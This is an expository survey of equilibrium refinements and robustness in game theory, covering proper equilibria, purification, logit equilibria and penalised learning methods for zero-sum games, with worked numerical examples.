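Adding an action that nobody should ever use can bring a discarded equilibrium back. Suppose each player in the first game can also quit. Both players receive the same payoff:

| | Left | Right | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Quit** | −3 | −1 | −4 |

Quitting is worse for each player than either of the other actions, whatever the opponent does. But if the row player means to play Bottom and slips to Top and Quit with probability t each, the column player expects −2t from Left and −t from Right, so Right is the best reply. By symmetry, Bottom is the best reply when the column player means to play Right and slips in the same way, so (Bottom, Right) is perfect.

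Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, rules out such trembles by assuming that players make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones. If one action is worse for a player than another, its probability must be at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of strategies that satisfy this condition and give every action positive probability. Near (Bottom, Right), slipping to Quit lowers the row player's payoff by about 1 and slipping to Top barely lowers it, so Quit must be far less likely than Top. Left is better for the column player whenever Top is more than twice as likely as Quit, so (Bottom, Right) is not proper.

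Myerson proves that every finite game has a proper equilibrium and that all proper equilibria are perfect. Van Damme proves that a proper equilibrium of a normal-form game induces a quasi-perfect equilibrium in every extensive-form game with that normal form.

In a variant of matching pennies, the row player hides a coin heads up or tails up. The column player either grabs the coin or guesses which side is up, and gets the coin if the guess is correct. In equilibrium the column player always grabs, and the row player may choose heads with any probability. All these equilibria are perfect, because the row player is indifferent if the column player mistakenly guesses heads and tails equally often. Only the equilibrium in which the row player chooses heads and tails equally often is proper. If heads were more common, guessing tails would be a worse mistake than guessing heads, so it would be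 much rarer. The row player should then almost always choose tails, which contradicts the assumption that heads is more common.

Myerson's assumption suits players who take more care when more is at stake. An adversary would instead choose the most harmful slips. In the game with Quit, a deviating partner does the most harm by quitting, and the players lose least from this if they have chosen Bottom and Right. (Bottom, Right) therefore survives small adversarial deviations, but not Myerson's trembles.

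### Noise in the payoffs

John Harsanyi perturbed the payoffs instead of the actions, in a 1973 paper that aimed to explain why anyone would play a mixed equilibrium. Each player's payoffs vary slightly at random, and only that player knows by how much. The players look random to each other, even though nobody makes mistakes or deliberately randomises.

In the stag hunt, suppose that hunting hare pays each hunter 3 + a, where a is private and equally likely to be anywhere between −A and A. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, a hunter chooses Stag when a is below 4q − 3. When both follow this rule, one equilibrium has

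q = (3 − A)/(4 − 2A).

This probability is 0.778 for A = 0.2 and 0.753 for A = 0.02, and it approaches 3/4, its value in the mixed equilibrium, as the noise vanishes. Harsanyi proved that, for almost all payoff tables, the same small disturbances produce every mixed equilibrium in this way. The result is called purification because each hunter, knowing their own payoff, plays a pure strategy.

The exceptions include equilibria with weakly dominated actions. In the first game, suppose Bottom and Right carry private bonuses that are as likely to be negative as positive. Then even a row player who is certain of facing Right prefers Top half the time. Left is therefore worth at least 1/2 to the column player, which is more than any small bonus for Right, so (Bottom, Right) disappears. But if the bonuses are always positive, (Bottom, Right) becomes strict and survives. Hillas and Kohlberg report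 a related result by Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine that no player has reason to leave any Nash equilibrium if an unexpected action can make players doubt that the game, including other people's payoffs, is as described.

McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium can also be read as a model of private payoff noise. If each action's payoff carries an independent shock from an extreme-value distribution with scale τ, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ). An entropy regulariser at temperature τ produces the same logit form, so the analyst can either treat payoffs as random or treat them as fixed and penalise predictable strategies.

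As the temperature τ falls to zero, any limit of logit equilibria is a Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, all three Nash equilibria can be reached this way. McKelvey and Palfrey select one by starting at a very high temperature, where everyone mixes evenly, and following the equilibrium continuously as the temperature falls. For almost all games, this path leads to a single Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, each hunter chooses Stag about 6% of the time at τ = 1 and almost never at low temperatures, so the path ends with both hunters choosing Hare.

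A logit limit need not be perfect. Consider a game in which the column player gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right whatever happens:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Any tremble makes Top strictly better than Bottom, so (Top, Left) is the only perfect equilibrium. At τ = 0.1, however, the column player chooses Right only 0.0045% of the time. Top's advantage is then so small relative to the temperature that the row player chooses it with probability 0.5001, and this probability tends to 0.5 as τ goes to zero. With the log barrier of the previous section, the chance of Right shrinks only in proportion to the regulariser's weight, and the probability of Top tends to 0.618. The limit therefore depends on the choice of regulariser.

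### Some trembles or every tremble?

An equilibrium is perfect if, for at least one sequence of shrinking trembles, the perturbed games have equilibria that converge to it. If an adversary picks the trembles to upset the equilibrium, it must be strictly perfect, which means that this condition holds however the minimum probabilities shrink.

Strict equilibria pass this test, and so do equilibria that already use every action, since they satisfy any small enough minimum without changing. All three equilibria of the stag hunt are therefore strictly perfect. But some games have no strictly perfect equilibrium:

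| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The column player plays Left, apart from slips. The row player must play Top as often as possible if Centre is the more likely slip, and Bottom as often as possible if Right is. No single strategy for the row player is close to both, so for any equilibrium of the original game, an adversary can choose slip probabilities that leave no equilibrium of the perturbed game nearby.

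Kohlberg and Mertens responded in 1986 by defining the solution as a set of equilibria. A set is strategically stable if every game with small enough trembles has an equilibrium close to some member of the set, and no smaller closed set has this property. Every finite game has a stable set. In this game, the stable set consists of (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Left). The row player can't determine which action to choose from the stable set alone, because the better choice depends on trembles that the player may not know.

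Suppose the column player strays from Left with total probability ε, the adversary chooses where to, and the row player wants the highest worst-case payoff. If the row player plays Top with probability p, the worst-case payoff is 1 − ε plus ε times the smaller of p and 1 − p. An even mix is therefore best for every ε above zero, and it is still an equilibrium strategy when ε reaches zero. The even mix maximizes the worst-case payoff even though it is not a best reply to most trembles. Maximizing the worst-case payoff is a less demanding condition, and some strategy always meets it.

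### Shrinking the uncertainty about payoffs

Crespi, Radi and Rocca's *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* studies robust equilibria as the set of uncertain payoffs shrinks to the original payoffs. It defines a player's opportunity cost of uncertainty as the extra payoff the player could get in the original game by switching from their cautious strategy to a best reply, while the others' strategies stay the same. A robust equilibrium is then an ε-approximate equilibrium of the original game, and the smallest such ε is the largest of the players' opportunity costs.

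If payoffs are linear or concave in the uncertain quantities, every robust equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium of the original game, with ε at most proportional to the level of uncertainty δ. Conversely, Crespi and colleagues show that every approximate equilibrium of the original game is a robust equilibrium for some uncertainty set.

As earlier examples showed, a small ε doesn't put the strategies near a Nash equilibrium. Crespi and colleagues give an example in which two players choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1.8, and the player who chooses x receives

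x(1 + α(1 − x) − y).

The other player's payoff has the same form. In the original game, α is 0.6, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose 0.727. At uncertainty level δ, α can be anything from 0.6 − 0.5δ to 0.6 + 0.2δ, which at full uncertainty (δ = 1) is the range from 0.1 to 0.8.

A low α hurts a player who chooses less than 1, and a high α hurts a player who chooses more. At exactly 1, α doesn't matter. Caution therefore draws the players towards 1. At full uncertainty, a player's best choice is exactly 1 whenever the other's is between 0.2 and 0.9. The game then has seven robust equilibria, one symmetric and three pairs that differ only in who chooses which number:

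| Choices at δ = 1 | Exists for | Largest gain from deviating in the original game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.917 and 0.917 | every δ | 0.072 |
| 1 and 0.5 | δ of at least 0.2 | 0.004 |
| 1.088 and 0.059 | δ above about 0.93 | 0.081 |
| 1.125 and 0 | δ above about 0.93 | 0.094 |

Only the symmetric equilibrium moves continuously to the Nash equilibrium as δ falls to zero. The equilibrium at 1 and 0.5 does not move until δ falls to 0.2, then vanishes. Just below 0.2, the only equilibrium has both players choosing about 0.75. A small error in the estimated uncertainty could therefore cause a large error in the predicted play.

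At full uncertainty, the equilibrium at 1 and 0.5 has by far the smallest possible gain from deviating, but it has no path to a Nash equilibrium. So an analyst who used this gain to predict which robust equilibrium survives would pick the wrong one.

Crespi and colleagues prove that a continuous path exists if each player's payoff is strictly concave in their own action and the robust equilibrium is unique at every level of uncertainty from the starting level down to zero. Both conditions hold in the example when the starting level is below 0.2. They also show that the opportunity costs shrink to zero along any such path if the original payoffs are continuous.

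### Equilibria that do not move

Some equilibria do not move under any small change in the payoffs. In *Robust equilibria in continuous games*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues identify these equilibria for games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions. Lotidis and colleagues study local equilibria, where no player gains by changing their action slightly, because payoffs in such games may not be concave.

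The result depends on how the analyst measures the size of a payoff change. If a change counts as small whenever it alters every payoff by little, no equilibrium is safe. Suppose a single player chooses x between 0 and 1 and receives x, so the best choice is 1. Now subtract

e · exp(2(x − 1)/e)

from the payoff. This never removes more than e, but at x = 1 it lowers the slope of the payoff from 1 to −1, so 1 is no longer the best choice. For e = 0.01, the new best choice is 0.9965. The optimum has barely moved, but it has moved. In a finite game, a small change to the payoff table cannot do this to a strict equilibrium, because expected payoffs are linear in a player's own mixed strategy and their slopes also change only slightly.

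Lotidis and colleagues therefore measure a perturbation by how much it changes the slopes, meaning the rates at which each player's payoff changes with their own action. An equilibrium stays put under all small perturbations of this kind if and only if there is some m above zero such that

v·z ≤ −m × length of z

for every direction z in which the players can move. Here v is the list of slopes at the equilibrium. Every possible move must therefore lose at a rate of at least m from the very start.

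If a perturbation changes the slopes by less than m, every move away from the equilibrium still loses at a positive rate, so the equilibrium survives. Conversely, if moving in some direction loses nothing at first, tilting the payoffs slightly in that direction makes the move profitable for at least one player. The largest m that satisfies the condition is also the smallest change in slopes that can upset the equilibrium.

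The condition can hold only at a corner of the set of possible actions. If the players could move both ways along some line, a loss in one direction would be a gain in the other. Even at a corner, the condition fails if the slope is zero in some direction. When the actions are mixed strategies in a finite game, the corners are pure strategies and the equilibria that do not move are the strict ones.

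In the earlier Cournot example, the price was 12 minus total output and each firm produced 4 units. That output is not at a corner, so even a tiny production cost changes it. If neither firm can produce more than 3 units, both produce 3. At that point each firm's profit would still rise with its own output at a rate of 3 per unit, so m = 3. Any perturbation that changes these slopes by less than 3 leaves both firms at capacity.

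Lotidis and colleagues list several kinds of games where almost all cases have an equilibrium of this type. These games include some routing games and Cournot markets in which firms have little or no power over prices. But the condition is strict and excludes many equilibria that would move only slightly. Wu and Jiang's older criterion requires only that every nearby game have an equilibrium near the original one.

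### Which equilibria can learners reach?

Equilibria that do not move when the game is slightly perturbed are also reliable outcomes of learning. Lotidis and colleagues study players who learn by follow-the-regularised-leader. Each player keeps a running total of the slopes they observe, which include random noise, multiplied by a constant step size. The player then chooses the action x that maximises total·x − h(x), where h is a regulariser. An entropy regulariser gives the logit rule.

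With any strongly convex regulariser, play converges to an equilibrium that doesn't move under small perturbations, with probability as close to 1 as desired, if the step size is small enough and the players start close enough. Near such an equilibrium, the payoff gradients push the players into the corner, so the running sums of the gradients grow in that direction faster than the noise can pull them back. If linear constraints define the possible actions, play approaches the equilibrium at a geometric rate with an entropic regulariser and reaches it exactly in finitely many rounds with a quadratic one. The players can also learn from their payoffs alone, by making small random changes to their actions to estimate the gradients.

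The running total is essential. Take the single player whose payoff is x, and suppose the noise is equally likely to be 2 or −2, so that the observed slope is 3 or −1. A player who takes a step from the current action each time, as in ordinary gradient ascent, keeps falling back from 1 whenever the slope looks negative. A player who uses the running total with a quadratic regulariser eventually stays at 1, because the total has risen far above 1 and a few bad observations hardly affect the choice. (The published example has noise of 1 or −1, which is too small to push the action down.)

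When learners use constant step sizes and the noise persists, their play has zero probability of converging to an equilibrium in the interior of the action set. For example, they never settle on the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, even though it survives every small tremble, Harsanyi's noise and the zero-temperature limit. In matching pennies, they never settle on the only equilibrium, which is mixed, although their average strategies may still approach it.

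At a corner with a slope of zero, the outcome can depend on the regulariser. Lotidis and colleagues consider a player who chooses x between 0 and 1 and receives −¾x^(4/3). The best choice is 0, but the slope shrinks to zero as the player approaches it, so the pull towards it weakens. Play never converges to 0 with the regulariser x ln x, but always does with −2√x. When the running total is −30, the pull is about 0.00003 with x ln x and 0.1 with −2√x. With x ln x, the pull fades too quickly to stop the noise from repeatedly carrying the player away. The example proves that convergence to such equilibria isn't guaranteed for every regulariser, but it doesn't rule out convergence for a suitable one.

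For finite games, Lotidis and colleagues also cite a theorem by Ritzberger and Weibull about the replicator dynamics, a model in which actions spread through a population when they earn more than average. As they state it, a set spanned by pure strategies is strategically stable exactly when the dynamics return to it after any small disturbance. Returning to the set does imply strategic stability, but the converse fails in the game above where Left always pays the column player 1 and Right pays 0. (Top, Left) survives every tremble, so it is strategically stable on its own. But if the row population starts evenly split between Top and Bottom and 1% of the column population plays Right, Right dies out before Top spreads much, and the row population stays close to an even split.

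## Can a perturbed game have exactly the same solution as the original?

A perturbed zero-sum game can have exactly the same solution as the original, even if that solution is a mixed strategy. If both players guard against an opponent who strays from equilibrium, their equilibrium strategies stay the same, however far they expect the opponent to stray. Adding a small quadratic penalty to one player's costs leaves that player's strategy the same but usually changes the opponent's. Penalising both players usually changes both strategies. This is a problem for the many learning algorithms that rely on a penalty to converge.

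### Guarding against a strayed opponent

Let (p\*, q\*) be an equilibrium of a zero-sum game with value v, and let B(q\*) be the row player's ambiguity set, the strategies around q\* that the row player guards against. Since p\* is a security strategy, U(p\*, σ) is at least v for every column strategy σ. No other row strategy p has a worst case above v, because B(q\*) contains q\* itself:

min over σ in B(q\*) of U(p, σ) ≤ U(p, q\*) ≤ v.

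So p\* is still a best response for a cautious row player. The same argument works for the column player, which means every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is also a strategically robust equilibrium, whatever the size and shape of the ambiguity sets.

Lanzetti and colleagues state that the converse also holds in finite games. To prove it, let (p, q) be a strategically robust equilibrium. The row player could secure v by using a security strategy, so p must pay at least v against everything in B(q), including q. The column player can likewise hold the row player to v, so U(p, q) is at most v. It is therefore exactly v, and nothing in B(q) pushes the row player below that. Now take any column strategy σ and move a small fraction t of the way from q towards it. If the result is still in B(q), then by linearity

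(1 − t)v + t U(p, σ) ≥ v,

so U(p, σ) ≥ v. Since σ was arbitrary, p is a security strategy. So is q, by the same argument, and two security strategies form an equilibrium in a zero-sum game.

An optimal transport set with a positive radius always contains such a small step. But the converse can fail if only one player is cautious. Suppose the row player in a coin game gets 1 if the coins match, −1 if they differ, and 0 for sitting out. The column player shows heads 55% of the time. A row player who trusted this would show heads and earn 0.1 on average. A row player who guards against deviations of 0.1 in total variation would sit out, because showing heads could earn −0.1 on average. If the column player isn't cautious, showing heads 55% of the time is a best response to an opponent who sits out. Neither player then wants to change in the perturbed game, but this isn't a Nash equilibrium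 of the original. If the column player also guards against even slight deviations, they have to mix evenly, since the row player might deviate toward heads or tails.

Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence can fail in the same way even if both players use them. Such a set around the strategy of always sitting out contains only that strategy, so the column player is in effect not cautious.

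The first half of the proof also works for an adversary who incurs a penalty for distorting the opponent's strategy, as long as the penalty is never negative and is zero for no distortion. The strategy p\* is then still worth at least v. Any other strategy is worth at most v, because the adversary can leave q\* unchanged without penalty. An equilibrium of a zero-sum game therefore remains an equilibrium under the kind of risk aversion Mazumdar and colleagues study, provided that the players choose precisely.

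The risk-adjusted game is no longer zero-sum. In matching pennies, where the original payoffs add up to 1, suppose the row player always shows heads and the column player mixes evenly. With entropic risk aversion of τ = 1, this is worth 0.38 to the row player and 0.5 to the column player. The total is 0.12 less than 1 because the row player dislikes the column player's randomness. At the equilibrium, the two values still add up to 1, because each player's own even mix removes the risk.

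When payoffs are uncertain, however, an adversary can change the payoff table in a way that breaks the guarantee the proof relies on. This could turn a zero-sum game into a stag hunt.

### A penalty on one player

Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization*, study a perturbation that looks much more disruptive. They add a quadratic penalty to one player's costs and leave the other player's payoffs alone. One of their examples is rock-paper-scissors with triple stakes when rock meets scissors. The table shows what the row player pays the column player:

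| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| **Paper** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Scissors** | 3 | −1 | 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the average payment is 0.

Now add ½m|p|² to the row player's cost, where |p| is the length of p and m is the perturbation strength. This penalty is smallest for an even mix, so it gives the row player a reason to play Paper less often. Suppose the row player moves probability t from Paper to Rock. A column player who responds with Rock or Paper then collects t on average, while the penalty falls by 0.4mt − mt². The row player's worst-case cost changes by

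t(1 − 0.4m) + mt².

This is positive for every t above zero if m is at most 2.5, so the move doesn't pay.

To rule out every other move as well, we can find a column strategy that makes (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) the row player's best response. It is

(0.2 + 0.08m, 0.6, 0.2 − 0.08m).

Against this strategy, adding a little probability to any action raises the row player's penalised cost at the same rate, 0.44m, so the row player can't gain by moving probability between actions. The column player has no reason to change either, because every action earns 0 against (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The two strategies form an equilibrium of the perturbed game as long as the column player's probability of Scissors isn't negative, which again holds for m up to 2.5. At m = 4, the row player moves to (0.275, 0.525, 0.2) and can lose 0.075 per round.

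### Why the strategy stays put

The row player's worst-case payment is the largest of several linear functions of p, one for each column action, so its graph is made of flat pieces with a kink at the bottom. The worst-case payment therefore rises by at least some α > 0 for each unit of distance from the row player's security strategies. The penalty is smooth, and its slope is at most m because a mixed strategy's length is at most 1. If m is below α, moving away from the security strategies raises the worst-case payment by more than it lowers the penalty.

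In detail, let p be any strategy, let p\* be the security strategy closest to it, and let s be the distance between them. Moving from p\* to p raises the worst-case payment by at least αs and lowers the penalty by at most m|p\*|s − ½ms². The net change in cost is at least

(α − m|p\*|)s + ½ms²,

which is positive for m below α. If m is larger, the same expression shows that the solution is within 2(1 − α/m) of a security strategy.

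In the rock-paper-scissors example, α is 1/√2, so the theorem guarantees exactness only for m up to about 0.71, although the true threshold is 2.5. The bound is conservative because the proof assumes that the penalty falls at its fastest possible rate in the direction where the payment rises most slowly.

If the player has several security strategies, a small penalty selects the one closest to an even mix.

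The same effect occurs throughout linear programming. Finding a security strategy is a linear program: choose p and the smallest number w such that no column action yields more than w. *Templates for Convex Cone Problems with Applications to Sparse Signal Recovery* (2010) includes a theorem that if a linear program has a unique solution, adding a sufficiently small quadratic penalty doesn't change it. The theorem allows penalties that ignore some of the variables, as the penalty here ignores w.

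### How small is small enough?

The analyst generally can't read the threshold off the payoff table, because finding it requires solving the original problem first, as Friedlander, Kubal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Average-case thresholds for exact regularization of linear programs*. By a result of Mangasarian and Meyer, the threshold is the reciprocal of a shadow price, the rate at which the penalty would fall if the player accepted a slightly worse payoff. In the example, accepting an extra worst-case payment of t lets the row player reduce ½|p|² by about 0.4t, so the threshold is 1/0.4 = 2.5.

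Friedlander and colleagues study typical thresholds by choosing the objective of the linear program at random. In one case, the feasible set is a cube in n dimensions, where each coordinate ranges from −1 to 1 and has its own random weight in the objective. A quadratic penalty leaves a coordinate at −1 or 1 as long as the penalty's strength is below the size of that coordinate's weight. The threshold is therefore the size of the smallest weight, and they show that on average it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This result doesn't carry over directly to games, but it suggests that larger problems may need weaker penalties.

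Even a small game can have a tiny threshold. Abe and colleagues analyse a game with three actions each, in which the row player pays γ, 2γ or 1 if both choose the first, second or third action, and nothing otherwise. The row player's strategy is exact up to

m = 2γ(2γ + 3)/(1 + 4γ − 4γ²).

This is 0.47 for γ = 0.1 and 0.058 for γ = 0.01.

The penalty must also have a finite slope at the solution. The slope of an entropy penalty is infinite wherever a probability is zero, so even a very weak one makes the player use every action. If the player's security strategies all leave some action out, an entropy penalty is never exact. Friedlander and colleagues note the same problem for linear programs over mixed strategies, whose solutions are usually single actions. But an entropy penalty can be exact if a security strategy uses every action. In rock-paper-scissors, moving probability from Paper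 to Rock lowers an entropy penalty of weight τ at an initial rate of τ ln 3, so the row player keeps the original strategy up to τ = 1/ln 3, or about 0.91.

### Only the penalised player's strategy is exact

The column player's strategy has to change so that the penalised row player is willing to keep its own. At m = 1, the column player's strategy is (0.28, 0.6, 0.12). A row player without a penalty could exploit this by always choosing Paper, which wins 0.16 per round on average.

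The same thing happened in the coin game with uncertain payoffs, where the row player's uncertainty changed only the column player's strategy.

Abe and colleagues find both equilibrium strategies by solving two perturbed games. Each game penalises a different player, and they keep the penalised player's strategy from each. They contrast this with Nesterov's older smoothing technique, which penalises only the opponent of the player whose strategy is wanted. Penalising the opponent makes the objective easier to minimise but moves its minimum.

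### Why penalising both players rarely works

If the column player also has a quadratic penalty, their best response changes gradually with the row player's strategy, so the row player's worst-case loss has no kink. A smooth function has zero slope at its minimum, so even a weak penalty on the row player moves the minimum unless the penalty also has zero slope there.

Abe and colleagues prove this for games with a unique equilibrium that uses every action, when neither player's equilibrium strategy is an even mix. Suppose the column player kept q\* in the perturbed game. All the row player's actions would then have the same expected payment, so the row player would care only about the penalty and would mix evenly. For q\* to be the column player's best response to this, the quantity c_j − mq\*_j would have to be the same for every column action j, where c_j is what action j collects from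 an even mix. Multiply this quantity by q\*_j − 1/n, where n is the number of column actions, and add up over j. The factors q\*_j − 1/n add up to zero, so the total is zero, which gives

m = (v − u)/(|q\*|² − 1/n),

where u is the average of all the entries in the table. At any other strength, the column player's strategy must change. The corresponding formula for the row player has u − v on top and |p\*|² and the number of row actions below.

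Since m must be positive, at most one player can keep their strategy, and only at a single penalty strength. In rock-paper-scissors, u and v are both zero, so neither player can keep theirs at any strength. Giving the players different penalty strengths doesn't change this, because each player's formula involves only their own strength.

Abe and colleagues find the exception in a version of matching pennies where the row player pays 1/3 if both show heads, pays 1 if both show tails, and receives 2/3 otherwise. In equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 5/8. The row player keeps this strategy when the perturbation strength m is 4/3. They suggest that both players' strategies might be exact at such a strength, but their own proof rules this out because it requires the other player to show heads with probability 1/2 instead of 5/8.

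Penalising both players leaves the equilibrium unchanged in some other games. If both equilibrium strategies already play every action equally often, as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the penalty doesn't move them. A strict equilibrium also stays the same under small quadratic penalties on both players, because switching to any other action lowers a player's payoff by a fixed amount.

The table shows how much the row player could lose per round by using the perturbed game's solution in the original rock-paper-scissors game.

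| Strength m | Both players penalised | Only the row player penalised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.229 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.075 |

### Why learners want a penalty at all

Simple learning rules can go round in circles in a zero-sum game. In matching pennies, let a and b be the amounts by which the row and column players' probabilities of heads exceed 1/2. The row player's payoff is 1/2 + 2ab, so the row player wants a to have the same sign as b and the column player wants it to have the opposite sign. Suppose the players take turns to move a small step in the direction that raises their own payoff:

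a becomes a + ηb, then b becomes b − ηa.

Here η is the step size. Starting near the equilibrium, the pair (a, b) circles it forever. If both players moved at the same time, the pair would spiral outwards, because a² + b² would grow by a factor of 1 + η² each round.

A quadratic penalty on the row player reduces a by a small fraction δ in each step, so a becomes (1 − δ)a + ηb. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the players now spiral inwards, and their distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 2.5% per round. The column player has no penalty, but b still converges because it responds to a.

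Learners could instead average their strategies over all rounds, since these averages approach equilibrium in a zero-sum game if neither player has regret. Abe and colleagues point out that this is impractical for large neural networks because it requires storing a model from every round. Another option is an optimistic method, in which each player predicts the opponent's next move and responds to that. Such methods converge in theory, but Abe and colleagues cite experiments in which the methods failed to converge when the players had to estimate their payoffs from samples.

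### How fast penalised learning converges

With a fixed penalty on both players, learning converges quickly, but to the equilibrium of the penalised game. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, prove this for entropy penalties of weight τ, where the solution is a logit quantal response equilibrium. In each round of one of their methods, each player computes a trial strategy in response to the opponent's current strategy, then updates their original strategy in response to the opponent's trial strategy. The update raises each old probability to the power 1 − ητ, multiplies it by exp(η × payoff) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

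Each round multiplies the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the solution by at most 1 − ητ. With the largest allowed step size η, the players need about 1 + 2L/τ rounds to reduce the divergence by a factor of e, where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. The total number of rounds depends on the number of actions only through a double logarithm.

*A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) introduces magnetic mirror descent, a simpler method that doesn't use a trial strategy. Each new strategy balances a high payoff against closeness to the previous strategy and to a fixed reference strategy called the magnet. If the magnet is an even mix, play again converges to the logit equilibrium at a geometric rate. However, the theorem allows only small steps, and the number of rounds it guarantees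 grows with L²/τ² instead of L/τ. For L = 1 and τ = 0.01, the method of Cen and colleagues needs about 200 rounds per factor of e, while the guarantee for magnetic mirror descent is about 10,000. Sokota and colleagues also prove convergence for extensive-form games, which consist of several moves and may hide information from the players. They describe this as the first geometric rate for logit equilibria of such games by a method that uses only gradients.

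Both players' penalties have to be small to get close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Cen and colleagues measure closeness by exploitability, the total the two players could gain by switching strategies. At the logit equilibrium, each player could gain at most τ times the entropy of their strategy, so with ten actions per player and τ = 0.01, exploitability is at most about 0.046. To reach a target exploitability of ε, Cen and colleagues set τ in proportion to ε. This requires about L/ε rounds, ignoring logarithms, so each extra decimal place of accuracy takes roughly ten times as many rounds.

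Abe and colleagues avoid this trade-off because their penalty doesn't have to shrink with the target. The penalised player takes a gradient step, and then the other player takes one in response. They prove that, for any fixed m, the distance to the perturbed game's equilibria shrinks geometrically if the step size is at most m/(m² + ‖A‖²), where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the payment table can lengthen a vector. If m is below the threshold, the penalised player's strategy converges to an exact equilibrium strategy of the original game.

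| Method | Who pays a penalty | What play approaches | Rounds, up to constants and logarithms of the number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues, fixed τ | Both | Logit equilibrium | (1 + L/τ) ln(1/ε) |
| Sokota and colleagues, fixed τ | Both | Logit equilibrium | (1 + L²/τ²) ln(1/ε) |
| Cen and colleagues, τ proportional to ε | Both | Nash equilibrium, within ε | L/ε, times a power of ln(1/ε) |
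| Abe and colleagues, m below the threshold | One | That player's exact Nash strategy | C ln(1/ε) |

The constant C depends on the game and can be very large. A smaller m also requires smaller steps. In the rock-paper-scissors example, ‖A‖² is 11, so the largest step the theorem allows is 0.083 for m = 1 but only 0.009 for m = 0.1.

Learners who don't know the threshold can start with any m and halve it until exploitability falls below the target. In rock-paper-scissors, six halvings bring m from 100 to below 2.5. Abe and colleagues prove that the number of halvings has a limit that doesn't depend on the target, so the total number of rounds still grows only with ln(1/ε). They report that the best earlier bound on rounds for a shrinking penalty on both players, by Liu, Ozdaglar, Yu and Zhang, grows with 1/ε. But they acknowledge that their own method can take longer in the worst case, because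 the threshold may be extremely small.

### Moving the centre of the penalty

Another solution keeps the penalty on both players but changes the strategies it favours. If the penalty measures distance from a reference strategy, and both reference strategies are equilibrium strategies, the original equilibrium remains a solution at any penalty strength, because neither player can raise their payoff by deviating and the penalty is already zero for both. The players don't know the equilibrium in advance, but they can solve the penalised game with one pair of reference strategies, use the solution as the next pair, and repeat.

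Regularized Nash Dynamics works this way, whereas magnetic mirror descent keeps its magnet fixed. Holeček and Lisý (2026) note in *NashDreamer* that Regularized Nash Dynamics provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, while magnetic mirror descent is guaranteed to converge only to the quantal response equilibrium, so its exploitability generally stays above zero.

In the biased rock-paper-scissors game with a quadratic penalty of strength 1 centred on an even mix, both players choose (0.286, 0.571, 0.143), and each could lose 0.143 per round to a best response. This loss falls to 0.031 after one reset and is about 0.010 after three, although the second reset increases it slightly.

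### What the experiments found

Abe and colleagues first tested their method on the biased rock-paper-scissors game and on a game with five actions per player and several equilibria, using m = 1 and averaging the results over 100 random starting points. Penalising one player led to an equilibrium strategy of the original game, while penalising both led to a point far from any equilibrium. The one-sided method also converged faster than an optimistic gradient method. In separate runs of rock-paper-scissors with m = 1.5, play without a penalty circled the equilibrium. With very small penalties, play reached the equilibrium but took longer.

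They then compared methods on five extensive-form games: two simplified forms of poker (Kuhn and Leduc), liar's dice with four-sided dice, and the card game Goofspiel with four and with five cards. They ran the one-sided method once for each player, with half the total updates each time. In every game it reduced exploitability at least as fast as the other gradient methods, and it reached an equilibrium, while the version with two penalties only came close to one.

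Abe and colleagues also compared the one-sided method with several forms of counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard way to solve poker games that reduces regret separately at each decision. The one-sided method had lower exploitability in most games, but not in Leduc poker, where it also needed its weakest penalty (0.0001, compared with 0.05 in four-card Goofspiel).

Abe and colleagues tuned the step size and penalty of each gradient method separately for each game, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods perform without tuning. The extensive-form experiments also used a different quadratic penalty, which weights each decision by how likely the player is to reach it. Updates with this penalty take less computation, but its slope can change arbitrarily fast at decisions the player rarely reaches. The convergence proof assumes a limit on how fast the slope changes, so it doesn't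 cover this penalty.

The experiments with fixed penalties on both players agree with the theory. Cen and colleagues solved random games with 100 actions per player and found geometric convergence to the logit equilibrium, with faster convergence at higher τ. Sokota and colleagues found the same for magnetic mirror descent in small extensive-form games and in single-move games with up to 50 actions per player, taken from a version of the board game Diplomacy. Magnetic mirror descent also approximated Nash equilibria about as well as counterfactual regret minimisation in games small enough to store a strategy for every situation. With neural networks, it reduced estimated exploitability in two larger games, Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 3×3 Dark Hex, in which players can't see all of their opponent's moves.

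## Do policies trained against an adversary hold up in experiments?

Policies trained against an adversary often do better in simulated tests than policies trained without one, but the gains vary widely between tasks, and some policies do worse. The theorems on action perturbations assume that the agent solves the perturbed game exactly, but a neural network trained by trial and error finds an approximate solution at best. The guarantees also cover only perturbations the adversary could have chosen, and a deployed robot may encounter others.

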